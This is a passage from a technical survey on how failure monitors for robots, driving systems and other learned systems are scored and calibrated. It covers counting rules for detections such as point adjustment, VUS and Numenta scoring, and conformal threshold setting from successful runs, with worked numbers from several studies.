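A CUSUM with one false alarm an hour has a mean delay of less than 18 steps, well within the 40-step limit. Changing the rule therefore helps far more than changing the threshold.

The same reasoning applies to the collision study. With the driving network UniAD, RiskMonitor-G detected 52.7%, 68.8% and 83.9% of episodes at 0.5, 1 and 2 false alarms a minute. If there are two episodes a minute, going from 0.5 to 1 false alarm is worthwhile when a missed episode is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a needless stop, and going from 1 to 2 is worthwhile when it is more than about 3.3 times as bad. If episodes were a thousand times rarer, these ratios would be a thousand times higher.

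When damage builds up steadily until the alarm, each step of delay has a cost, $C_{\text{step}}$. If trouble starts with probability $p$ at each step, the cheapest normal run length for a CUSUM is approximately

$$\gamma^{*} = \frac{I\,C_{\text{stop}}}{p\,C_{\text{step}}}.$$

In the worked example, where trouble occurs every ten hours, if one step of delay is as bad as five needless stops, the best rate is one false alarm an hour, or a normal run length of 36,000 steps. If a step of delay is only a twentieth as bad as a needless stop, the best rate falls to one false alarm every 100 hours, and the mean delay rises from 1.8 to 2.7 seconds.

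## How the rules for counting a detection change the result

Counting hits and false alarms requires a rule for matching alarms to failures. A failure may last for dozens of steps, and a monitor may flag all of them, only the last few, or a step just before the labelled start. Rules differ in how they score these cases, so the choice of rule can determine which threshold or window looks best.

### One sequence under four rules

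Suppose that a robot's monitor produces the following 24 scores, and that an object is slipping from the gripper from step 13 to step 20:

| Steps | Scores |
|---|---|
| 1–12, normal | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 13–20, labelled failure | 0.4, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 |
| 21–24, normal | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags six of the eight abnormal steps, starting at step 14, but also raises false alarms at steps 3, 7 and 10. With a threshold of 0.75, it raises no false alarms but flags only steps 18 to 20.

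The simplest rule judges every step separately. Researchers usually combine the precision $P$ and the detection rate $R$ into an $F_1$ score, which gives them equal weight:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*Point adjustment* treats the whole labelled span as detected if the monitor flags any step in it, then calculates $F_1$ step by step. Both thresholds have a detection rate of 100% under this rule, so their $F_1$ scores differ only because of false alarms.

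An *event rule* counts the failure once, as a hit or a miss, and each separate false alarm once. It often includes a tolerance period, and an alarm counts as a hit only if it comes within that period. If the period is the first three steps of the slip, the lower threshold gives a hit and the higher one a miss.

The fourth rule comes from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, designed to reward early alarms. Only the first alarm inside a window around the anomaly earns credit. Its value depends on its position $y$, which runs from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end:

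$$\sigma(y) = \frac{2}{1+e^{5y}} - 1$$

The labelled span serves as the window here. An alarm at its start scores 0.99, one halfway through scores 0.85, and one three quarters of the way through scores 0.55. In the standard weighting, a false alarm far from any window lowers the score by 0.11.

| Rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Point adjustment | 0.84 | 1.00 |
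| Event rule, alarm within three steps | 0.40 | 0 |
| Event rule, alarm within six steps | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Numenta | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The lower threshold is better under the step-by-step rule and the three-step event rule, and the higher threshold is better under the other rules. Doubling the event rule's tolerance period to six steps reverses its result, because the higher threshold first raises an alarm on the sixth step of the slip.

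The tolerance period should depend on how much time is needed to respond to an alarm. SelfOracle allowed for this by ending its labelled windows 50 frames before the crash. Numenta's windows depend instead on the length of the recording. Together they cover 10% of each file, and each is centred on its anomaly's label. With these windows, an alarm can receive most of the credit even if it comes too late to act on. The timestep-wise accuracy used in FIPER's tests penalises a delay in proportion to its length.

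### Why point adjustment favours random alarms

Point adjustment has a reasonable basis. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) explains that an operator who gets one alarm during an anomaly can find the rest of it by looking at the data. But the rule can count one lucky alarm as hundreds of correct steps, while each false alarm still counts as one wrong step.

If a monitor flags steps at random with probability $p$, its chance of hitting a span of $L$ steps at least once is

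$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

The table shows the results when a monitor flags 1% of steps at random and 10% of all steps are abnormal:

| Length of each labelled span | Spans hit | $F_1$ with point adjustment | $F_1$ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 100 steps | 63% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 500 steps | 99% | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Random alarms hit 63% of the 100-step spans only if they are scattered. The same number of alarms in randomly placed blocks of ten would hit only about 10%. Smoothing groups alarms into such blocks, so point adjustment can make a noisy score look better than a smoothed one.

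*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed that, under point adjustment, random scores outperformed the published detectors on four of five benchmark datasets. Many reported improvements could therefore have come from the scoring rule rather than better detection.

Sørbø and Ruocco suggest calculating precision before the adjustment. In the example with 500-step spans, this would cut the random monitor's $F_1$ from 0.95 to 0.18, because only 10% of its alarms fall on abnormal steps.

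### What later benchmarks use

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which credits the whole span only if the monitor flags at least K% of it. Random hits then raise the score much less, but a brief early alarm gets no credit, even though it may be all that an operator needs. Another variant gives credit only for an alarm within the first $k$ steps of the anomaly. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) combines such a delay limit with a rule that counts each anomaly as one event, regardless of its length.

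*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 checked recordings from 40 datasets, and compared ten measures on simple artificial cases. With point adjustment, random anomaly scores got 0.73, close to the 0.80 for an alarm that overlapped half of the anomaly. With VUS-PR, the benchmark's main measure, the random scores got 0.09 and the half-overlapping alarm got 0.61.

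*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports results with point adjustment, but it also reports the plain $F_1$ score and the area under the curve of PA%K scores for every K from 0 to 100.

### Averages over all thresholds and tolerances

VUS stands for "volume under the surface". Boniol, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *VUS*, describe it as a way to avoid choosing either a threshold or a tolerance length. The measure gives partial credit for alarms near an anomaly. In the version that Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, use, an alarm $d$ steps outside the labelled span earns

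$$\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{2b}}$$

of the full credit, where $b$ is the tolerance length on each side. The credit falls from 1 at the edge of the span to 0.71 at distance $b$, and is zero beyond that.

For each tolerance length, the researchers vary the threshold and calculate the area $A_b$ under a curve of precision against detection rate. VUS-PR is the average of these areas up to a maximum tolerance $B$:

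$$\text{VUS-PR} = \frac{1}{B+1}\sum_{b=0}^{B} A_b$$

A related measure, VUS-ROC, does the same with the ROC curve. Both measures also multiply the detection rate by the share of anomalies that the monitor flagged at least once.

VUS-PR averages over thresholds, so a researcher can't pick a flattering one, but an operator has to use a single threshold, and VUS-PR doesn't show how well any particular one works. For example, *LEAP* (2026) compares several families of detectors on TSB-AD's multivariate recordings, and the best member of one family has a mean VUS-PR of 0.48. Two different monitors could both score about 0.48. One might find 45% of abnormal steps with no false alarms but have a precision of 5% at any higher detection rate. The other might have a precision of 48% at every detection rate. The first suits a robot that stops at every alarm, while the second suits a reviewer who wants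 to catch nearly everything and can check about twice as many flags as there are real cases.

Liu and Paparrizos treat setting the threshold as "an orthogonal problem" to comparing detectors. This is reasonable for ranking scores, but it misses differences like the one between SelfOracle's VAE and LSTM, which ranked cases almost equally well but detected very different shares of failures.

VUS also scores an alarm ten steps before the labelled span the same as one ten steps after it, even though the later alarm is useless if the span ends in a crash.

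The maximum tolerance used in VUS-PR still affects the result. When Sylligardos and colleagues raised it from 2 to 128 steps, a fine-tuned version of the detector MOMENT rose from 13th place to first, while TimesFM fell from first to fifth. The average VUS-PR of a random score rose from 0.03 with no tolerance to 0.16 with a maximum of 128 steps.

Boniol and colleagues' alternative, AutoVUS, sets a tolerance for each anomaly and detector based on how far the result exceeds that of a random score. This reduces the random score's result to 0.04 and makes it easier to see which detectors locate anomalies precisely. But the tolerance then depends on the detector's behavior rather than on how much time an operator has. Boniol and colleagues recommend using a single tolerance when the right length is known, and for a safety monitor the response time often determines that length.

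### Settings chosen on the test data

When researchers try many thresholds or windows on test data and report the best, part of the result is luck. Suppose ten settings each detect half of all failures in the long run. In a test with 20 failures, the best setting would detect 67% on average if their results were independent. With 200 failures, it would detect about 55%. The overestimate is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring thresholds flag many of the same failures. It grows as researchers try more settings and shrinks as the test includes more failures.

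The Numenta benchmark searches for the threshold that gives each detector its highest score on the full dataset. A detector that produced random numbers scored 16.8 out of 100 after this search, while one that never raised an alarm scored 0. Lavin and Ahmad attribute the random detector's points to the search. Their own detector scored 64.7, so the ranking at the top was not just luck, but the search could account for a substantial part of a score of 20 or 30.

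Repeated runs cause the same problem. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, generated up to 41 random scores for each of 250 recordings and kept the best. The table gives the share of recordings on which this best random score did at least 90% as well as the best of six real detectors. Affiliation $F_1$ gives alarms more credit the closer they are in time to anomalies.

| Measure | One random score | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
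|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation $F_1$ | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Random scores are less likely to do well by chance under VUS-PR because their precision stays close to the share of steps that are abnormal, which had a median of 0.34% in these recordings. The ROC area of a random score, however, varies widely around 0.5 when there is only one short anomaly, so the best of many random scores can have a high area. VUS-PR offers less protection when anomalies are common. On the Numenta recordings, where a median of 10% of steps were abnormal, the best of 41 random scores reached the 90% mark under VUS-PR on 25% of recordings.

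The usual remedy is to choose settings on one set of recordings and test them on another. TSB-AD reserves about 15% of each dataset for choosing the detectors' internal settings, but for measures that need a threshold, it still uses the threshold that scores best on the evaluation data. Someone without failure labels can't find that threshold, so these $F_1$ scores show what the anomaly score could achieve at best. The same applies when the smoothing window is chosen from test outcomes, as in FIPER's comparison.

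### A higher score with more false alarms

Dhyani and Mukherjea (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry*, found that changing the threshold to improve a benchmark score can make the monitor worse. They used measurements taken every five minutes from IBM's cloud services over four and a half months, with 25 labelled incidents. Lowering the threshold could raise the Numenta score by producing earlier detections, but it also sharply increased false alarms. They instead chose a threshold of 0.9973, where false alarms were few and small adjustments barely changed the score. Choosing a threshold this way requires labelled incidents.

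Changing parts of one detector, a network that reconstructs the measurements, produced the same trade-off. One change rescaled the network's errors using medians, which made the detector much more sensitive. Another suppressed brief spikes and repeated alarms. The table counts the five-minute intervals flagged in about 92 days of test data, which contained 873 abnormal intervals.

| Version | Numenta score | Abnormal intervals flagged | False alarms | False alarms per day |
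|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0 | 10 | 250 | 2.7 |
| Rescaling only | 41.2 | 125 | 3,318 | 36 |
| Suppression only | 8.5 | 2 | 47 | 0.5 |
| All changes | 21.3 | 5 | 66 | 0.7 |

The version with rescaling alone scored nearly twice as high as the complete version but raised 50 times as many false alarms. Dhyani and Mukherjea preferred the complete version because false alarms can trigger unnecessary scaling of cloud services and lead engineers to ignore alerts. However, the complete version missed 13 of the 18 incidents in the test data.

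The high score also depends heavily on the penalty for a false alarm. At the standard penalty of 0.11, the detector would lose 365 points for its 3,318 false alarms and earn at most 18 for detecting all 18 incidents, a far worse result than raising no alarms. The study's scoring must therefore have merged neighbouring false alarms or penalised each one much less. An operator who saw only the score of 41.2 would not know that there were 36 false alarms a day.

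### From servers to learned systems

Much of this evidence comes from servers, spacecraft and industrial machines, so the detector rankings may not carry over to robot policies or language models, whose scores and failures are different. The effects of the counting rules should still carry over, because they follow from arithmetic. For both a server outage and a robot's failed grasp, a long labelled span is easier to hit at random, and reporting the best of ten thresholds overstates the detector's performance.

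Some problems with counting detections are probably worse for learned systems. An alarm midway through a server incident may still help, because the incident can last for hours, but an alarm after a car has left the road is too late. Failures also tend to come at the end of a robot's run, and Liu and Paparrizos warn that datasets with this pattern favour detectors that flag the final steps. A monitor whose score rises with time would do well on the failed runs, and only its false alarms on long successful runs would reveal the problem.

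Counting one alarm as a detection of a whole run or conversation is reasonable if the same rule applies to normal cases. Anthropic's probe, for example, flags a whole exchange, harmful or harmless, if its score crosses the threshold once. Unlike point adjustment, this rule makes long harmless exchanges easier to flag falsely as well as making long harmful ones easier to detect.

For results to be comparable, a report on a monitor must give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, the unit of each rate, and the number of failures and normal runs behind them. It must also state the smoothing window, how the researchers chose the threshold and window and on which data, and how many settings and random seeds they tried. For the counting rule, it must state when a labelled failure starts and ends, how early or late an alarm may come, and whether neighbouring alarms count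 as one. Lead times should cover all failures, including missed ones, and a random monitor scored under the same counting rule gives a baseline.

Researchers might then report a robot monitor's result like this: "We used a 10-step average and set the threshold from 50 successful runs, with a target false-alarm rate of 5% per run. We tried no other settings. The monitor raised false alarms in 9 of 200 new successful runs. It raised alarms before 31 of 40 dropped objects, 24 of them at least two seconds before the drop."

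## Setting the threshold from successful operation alone

An engineer with no recorded failures can record successful runs and set the threshold so that few of them would have raised an alarm. Methods for this differ mainly in their assumptions about rare high scores and in whether their false-alarm rate applies to a single step or a whole run.

### Ranking single scores

The simplest choice is an empirical quantile. The engineer sorts the scores from normal operation and sets the threshold so that the share of scores above it equals the target false-alarm rate. With 10,000 recorded scores and a target of one false alarm in 1,000 steps, ten scores should lie above the threshold. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

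This method is imprecise because only a handful of scores determine the threshold. If $m$ recorded scores lie above the threshold, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from the target by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 32% for ten scores and 10% for 100. For a target of one in 10,000 steps, the threshold in this example is the highest recorded score, and the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,700 to one in 400,000. The record can't be used to set a threshold for a stricter target, because it contains no higher scores. A 17-minute record of 10,000 scores is therefore too short for a target of one false alarm an hour.

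Correlation between scores makes this worse. If the ten highest scores all come from the same second of one run, they provide little more information than a single observation.

### Fitting a curve to the highest scores

Extreme value theory can extend a threshold beyond the highest recorded score. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, use a method called peaks over threshold. Stocco and Calzana fitted their gamma curve to all the scores, so ordinary scores largely determined its tail. Peaks over threshold uses only the scores above a high level $t$. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed such a level roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

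$$P(S-t > x \mid S>t) \approx \left(1+\frac{\gamma x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how far the scores typically go above $t$. The shape $\gamma$ describes how quickly the tail dies out. It is negative if the scores have a finite maximum, zero if the tail is exponential and positive if very high scores are relatively common. If $N_t$ of $n$ recorded scores exceed $t$, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of $q$ per step is

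$$z_q = t + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\gamma}-1\right].$$

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 scores exceed $t=2.054$, by 0.367 on average with a standard deviation of 0.333. These are the values to expect from the worked monitor's standard normal scores. The Pareto curve with the same mean and spread has $\gamma=-0.106$ and $\sigma=0.406$. For one false alarm in 10,000 steps, $qn/N_t$ is 0.005, so

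$$z_q = 2.054 + \frac{0.406}{-0.106}\left(0.005^{\,0.106}-1\right) \approx 3.70.$$

The correct threshold is 3.72, so the actual false-alarm rate would be only 8% above the target. A real fit would rarely be this good, because with 200 peaks the threshold has a standard error of about 0.17, enough to roughly double or halve the false-alarm rate. The assumed shape of the curve also matters more the further the curve extends past the data. For one false alarm in a million steps, the same curve gives a threshold of 4.54 instead of the correct 4.75, which would cause 2.8 times as many false alarms as intended even with no sampling error.

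The method assumes that scores are independent and keep the same distribution, and that $t$ is high enough for the Pareto approximation but low enough to leave plenty of peaks. Scores from a robot or a car violate independence because their peaks come in clusters, so 200 peaks might represent only 20 separate occasions. The fit also gives an estimate, with no guarantee for a small sample. Robot teams usually have a few dozen successful runs, and most recent work on robot monitors ranks whole runs instead.

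### Ranking whole runs

Conformal calibration takes one number from each successful run, its highest score:

$$M_i = \max_t S_{i,t}$$

If the monitor smooths its scores, $S_{i,t}$ is the smoothed value. With a constant threshold, a run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. Limiting how often the highest scores of new runs exceed the threshold therefore limits the fraction of runs with false alarms.

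Suppose that the $n$ recorded runs and the next successful run are exchangeable, so that their order carries no information. The next run's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in a ranking of all of them. Sort the recorded values from lowest to highest and use the $k$-th, $M_{(k)}$, as the threshold. The next run exceeds it only by taking one of the top $n+1-k$ places, so

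$$P\left(M_{\text{new}} > M_{(k)}\right) \le \frac{n+1-k}{n+1}.$$

To keep this at or below a chosen rate $\alpha$, the rank has to be

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The distribution of the scores doesn't appear anywhere in the argument.

Neighbouring steps can be correlated to any degree, because the calculation never treats them as separate observations. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, which tests monitors on a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. Only the runs need to be exchangeable. The drawback is that a run with 600 scores counts as only one observation.

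Exchangeability between runs can also fail. Ward and colleagues list changes in the surroundings, operators' habits, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why a guarantee from the calibration data may not hold in use. A more avoidable problem arises when the score is trained on the calibration runs. A network usually gives lower scores to its training data, so the threshold comes out too low for new runs. Römer and colleagues used the same successful runs to train FIPER's observation score and to set its thresholds. They acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate runs, but report that sharing them worked well.

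### What a small set of runs can guarantee

With 19 successful runs and $\alpha=5\%$, the rank is $\lceil 20 \times 0.95\rceil = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 values. The next successful run has a one-in-20 chance of exceeding it.

That 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have recorded. Once the threshold is fixed, the monitor has one true false-alarm rate, which may be higher or lower. This rate exceeds $x$ only if all 19 values fell in the lowest $1-x$ of the distribution, which has probability $(1-x)^{19}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $x=14.6\%$. One calibration set in 20 therefore produces a monitor that interrupts more than 14.6% of successful runs, and the engineer cannot tell from the 19 runs whether this has happened.

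| Successful runs | Threshold for $\alpha=5\%$ | Average false-alarm rate per run | Rate exceeded with one set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none; the largest value gives | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 19 | largest value | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 50 | second largest | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 99 | fifth largest | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| 199 | tenth largest | 5.0% | 7.8% |

An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% needs at least 59 successful runs, with the threshold set at the highest anomaly score among them. With 59 runs, the false-alarm rate averages 1.7%, so the monitor misses some failures that it would detect if the threshold were set for an average rate of 5%.

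With ten runs, setting the threshold at the largest value gives a bound of 1/11, or 9.1%. For any lower target, the formula requires the 11th of ten values, so only an infinite threshold satisfies it. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds for their two real robot tasks from ten runs each and averaged their results over ten targets from 1% to 10%, but the guarantee could cover only the 10% target.

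### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold must be above the highest scores that successful runs reach at any point. Suppose these runs score around 1 early and around 4 late, and sometimes up to 1 higher. The threshold must then be about 5, so it misses a failure that raises an early score from 1 to 3, even though no successful run has scored 3 that early.

A conformal band follows the typical course of a run. The engineer divides the successful runs into two groups and uses the first to compute the mean score $\mu_t$ at each step and a width $s_t$, which can be constant or larger at steps where successful runs vary more. Each run $j$ in the second group then contributes its largest excess over the mean, measured in widths:

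$$D_j = \max_t \frac{S_{j,t}-\mu_t}{s_t}$$

Applying the same rank formula to these values gives a multiplier $c$, and the threshold at step $t$ is $\mu_t + c\,s_t$. Because each run again contributes one number, the bound on false alarms covers the whole run. The small-sample limits depend on the number of runs in the second group alone, so a band needs more data than a constant threshold.

A third option is to set a separate threshold at each time step, using the quantile that only the target share of successful runs exceed at that step. This controls the false-alarm rate at each step but doesn't guarantee it for the whole run, where the rate can be many times the target. The appendix of the FIPER paper describes a version that assumes scores are normally distributed at each step and sets the threshold at their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.

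#### FIPER's comparison

Römer and colleagues tried all three types with FIPER's usual rule, which requires both scores to exceed their thresholds. The results are averages over the five tasks, and detection time is again a fraction of the maximum run length.

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm | Detection time | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
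| Band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Separate for each moment | 91% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Replacing the constant threshold with a band raised detection by 13 percentage points and false alarms by 3. This is a real improvement because it comes from comparing each score with others from the same stage of a run. Replacing the band with separate thresholds raised both detection and false alarms by 19 points. Any lower threshold would produce much of that change, although the alarms also came considerably earlier. Römer and colleagues conclude that the two conformal types are better suited to detecting failures in progress than to predicting them.

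Even the threshold types with a guarantee exceeded their target false-alarm rates, which averaged 5.5%. The constant threshold raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs and the band in 16%. The guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration, and many test runs took place in deliberately altered conditions.

Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds hid a larger gap between the intended and actual false alarm rates. Each score had an average target of 5.5%, so a variant that raised an alarm when either score exceeded its threshold should have flagged at most 11% of successful runs. It flagged 57% with the constant thresholds and 82% with the bands. At least one score therefore raised far more false alarms than intended, and FIPER's lower rate depended on the other score staying below its threshold.

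### FAIL-Detect on six robot tasks

Xu and colleagues, who built the monitor FAIL-Detect, ran the broadest test of calibration from successes alone. They compared nine scores, seven of their own choosing and two from earlier monitors, on robot policies trained on human demonstrations.

The researchers simulated four tasks: putting a square nut on a rod, moving a can between bins, assembling a frame, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. They altered the conditions by raising a camera 10 cm partway through the run. They also used a real two-armed robot for two tasks. In one, it folded a towel twice and pushed it to the corner of a table. In the other, it set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. To alter the conditions here, they had a person pull the towel after the first fold, placed an unfamiliar spatula beside a crumpled towel, or used a green cleaning towel when the policy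 had seen only white and grey ones.

Two of the nine scores estimate how unlikely an observation is. Two more use networks designed to indicate uncertainty about unfamiliar input, and another two check whether a network trained on successes still behaves as expected. The other three, which use no extra network, measure jerky movement, disagreement between successive plans (STAC, described earlier) and distance from clusters of past observations. All except STAC used a conformal band with a target of 5%.

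The most consistent score was Xu and colleagues' own, logpZO. It uses a network trained to transform observations from successful runs into standard normal noise. The score is the squared distance of a transformed observation from the centre of that distribution, which tends to be unusually large when the observation is unfamiliar. In simulation, logpZO was among the three most accurate scores in 11 of 16 comparisons. It took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, whereas STAC, which generates 256 plans at each step, took 1.45 seconds and was too slow to test on the real robot.

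Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The best score averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because the test outcomes determined which score was best. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean, for example, that the monitor catches 62% of failures and interrupts 10% of successes.

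Xu and colleagues also replaced STAC's constant threshold with a band. On the nut task, the average detection time fell from step 352 to step 119. Successful runs took 151 steps on average, so the original alarms came long after a successful run would have ended. Detection became faster in all eight simulated settings, but accuracy fell in three. Their accuracy measure here weights the detection rate by the share of successful runs, so it mostly reflects that rate on tasks where the policy usually succeeds.

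#### Sensitivity to the target rate

The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 1% to 10% with logpZO. In simulation, higher values led to more detected failures and more false alarms, as expected. They judged 5% a good compromise. On the real robot, changing $\alpha$ made much less difference, which they attributed to the small number of runs.

The rank formula explains why. In simulation, the band widths came from at least 523 successful runs for one type of policy and at least 70 for the other, but on hardware they came from between 12 and 23. With 23 runs, every whole-number target from 5% to 8% selects the same value, and no finite threshold meets a target below 4.2%. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs, and five of the eight hardware calibrations had fewer. Xu and colleagues used the ordinary quantile of the recorded values, which is always finite, but the 5% guarantee doesn't hold for it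 with so few runs.

The hardware test sets were also small, at 20 or 50 runs. Some contained five or fewer failures, so one more detection could raise the detection rate by 20 percentage points or more.

#### Successful runs in altered settings

In simulation, bands set in ordinary conditions still worked well after the camera moved. On the real robot, most scores did worse in altered settings. With some scores, the monitor raised an alarm on nearly every successful run.

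Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. That may be right for a robot that works near people, but they are false alarms for an operator who only wants the towel folded. Redefining success after seeing which runs the monitor flagged is also risky.

Performance improved when the researchers set the band from successful runs in the altered setting. Doing so requires someone to know that conditions have changed and to collect new successful runs there, with a policy that may rarely succeed. In the altered spill task, one policy succeeded in only about half its attempts.

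### Surgical and cable-handling robots

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 19 successful runs and a 5% target in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their monitor uses a world model, a network that learns how a scene normally changes in response to the robot's commands. Its score measures how poorly the latest image fits what the model learned from successful demonstrations, given the preceding images and commands.

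The tests covered picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt with a real surgical robot. The test set had 320 failures of 20 kinds, most of them induced, and 80 successful runs. With a constant threshold for each task, the monitor using the robot's wrist camera detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs.

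That 2.5% is two runs out of 80, both from the ring task, where the rate was therefore 10%. This doesn't mean that the calibration failed there. If all 39 runs are exchangeable, the chance that at least two of the 20 test runs exceed all 19 calibration runs is

$$\frac{20}{39}\times\frac{19}{38} \approx 26\%.$$

One such result among four tasks is roughly what we should expect. To see how much the choice of calibration runs mattered, Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 500 random divisions of the successful runs. The detection rate averaged 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. The score separated most failures from successes so clearly that moving the threshold made little difference.

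A band did worse than the constant threshold here, detecting 87.5% of failures with no false alarms. With the action score adapted from FIPER, the band detected 10.0% of failures with 17.5% false alarms, while the constant threshold detected 29.4% with none. Bands had done better in FIPER's own tests. A band helps when normal scores follow a similar course in every run. If runs reach the same stage at different times, the mean score at step 100 mixes several stages and is a poor guide to what is normal.

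Huang and colleagues also examined whether to calibrate on runs by the policy or by the human experts who trained it. The highest scores in the policy's successful runs were typically 2.2–8.4% lower than in the experts' demonstrations and varied less. A threshold set from the demonstrations would therefore probably have been higher and missed more failures.

Ward and colleagues had even less data, with 14 successful cable-handling runs for setting and testing thresholds and nine failures, mostly dropped cables. They randomly split the successes in half 32 times, each time setting a threshold from seven runs with a target false-alarm rate of 15% and testing it on the other seven. Their best anomaly score, the uncertainty in a world model's predictions, raised no alarm on 87.9% of successful runs on average and caught 95.1% of failures.

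The rate for successes met the 85% target on average, but its standard deviation across the divisions was 17 percentage points. A team that sets a threshold once from seven runs gets one of these outcomes and can't tell which. Even if the team set the threshold at the largest of the seven values, the true false-alarm rate would exceed 35% for one calibration set in 20.

One comparison in the study casts doubt on the thresholds. Random halves of the same 14 runs are exchangeable, so the bound on false alarms should hold on average for any score, even a random one. An ordinary 85% quantile of seven values should produce false alarms in at most about 25% of runs, but a score that Ward and colleagues generated at random produced them in 45%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap across 32 random divisions, so the calculation may have differed from the published description.

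### The same target for different scores

These methods leave only the false-alarm target to the engineer, and the best target varies widely between scores. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) show this in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, which monitors the paths of objects on a workbench and the distances between them. One of its scores compares these paths with expert demonstrations. The other comes from a network that predicts where the objects will move next. Rolland and colleagues use successful demonstrations to set a band for each score. They call the bands' false-alarm level approximate because they left out the "+1" in the rank formula.

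They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. The path score performed best with $\alpha$ between 5% and 15%, while the prediction score became competitive only with $\alpha$ between 85% and 99%. An engineer who set $\alpha$ to 5% for both scores would have judged the prediction score almost useless.

A target of 99% allows up to 99% of normal runs to contain a false alarm, but Rolland and colleagues measured false alarms per step. At that target the monitors flagged only 10–15% of normal steps, and at a 5% target they flagged 0.2–3%. Most of the gap between the targets and these rates probably reflects the difference in units, although the paper presents it as a failure to match the nominal level.

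The study also shows roughly how much performance drops when the threshold is set without failures. The path score's coefficient fell from 0.75 to 0.68 on one dataset and from 0.72 to 0.64 on the other when the best threshold for the test data was replaced with conformal bands, averaged over a range of targets. The prediction score's coefficient fell from 0.49 to 0.35 and from 0.63 to 0.57. The strongest competing methods also changed, from simple comparisons of trajectories on both datasets before calibration to a method that detects unusual image regions on one dataset and logpZO on the other after it.

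### Why misses have no bound

Conformal calibration bounds false alarms because the next successful run resembles the recorded ones. A failed run doesn't have to resemble them, so its highest score could be anywhere. Whatever threshold we set from successes, one kind of failure could always score below it and another always above it. The recorded successes would be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from those runs alone which case applies.

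A bound on false alarms does not guarantee that a monitor detects failures. A monitor that ignores the robot and raises an alarm in a random 5% of runs satisfies a 5% bound but detects only 5% of failures. One that never raises an alarm also satisfies the bound and detects none. Römer and colleagues accordingly describe their guarantee as one about recognising successes, not failures.

Huang and colleagues' results show how wide the range can be in practice. Each monitor below had its thresholds set from the same 19 successful runs per task, with the same 5% target:

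| Score | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| World model, wrist camera | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| Unlikeliness of observations (logpZO), wrist camera | 2.5% | 61.9% |
| World model, fixed camera | 0% | 46.2% |
| World model's uncertainty, fixed camera | 1.2% | 1.6% |

All four met the target for false alarms, but their detection rates ranged from almost zero to almost 100%. Without the 320 recorded failures, an engineer would have seen only the middle column. A monitor can also miss one type of failure entirely, which the averages don't show. With the fixed camera, the world-model score detected all 20 cases in which blood obscured the view during the needle task, but none of the 20 insecure grasps of the needle.

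A bound on the false-alarm rate doesn't make an individual alarm trustworthy either. Xu and colleagues write that a score outside the band allows one to "confidently reject" that the situation is normal. But one of their policies succeeded in 98% of its attempts to move the can. With failures that rare, at least 71% of the alarms from a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would be false.

Bounding misses takes the same ranking argument applied to failures. If an engineer has recorded $m$ failed runs and sets the threshold just below the lowest of their highest scores, the next failure goes undetected with a probability of at most

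$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

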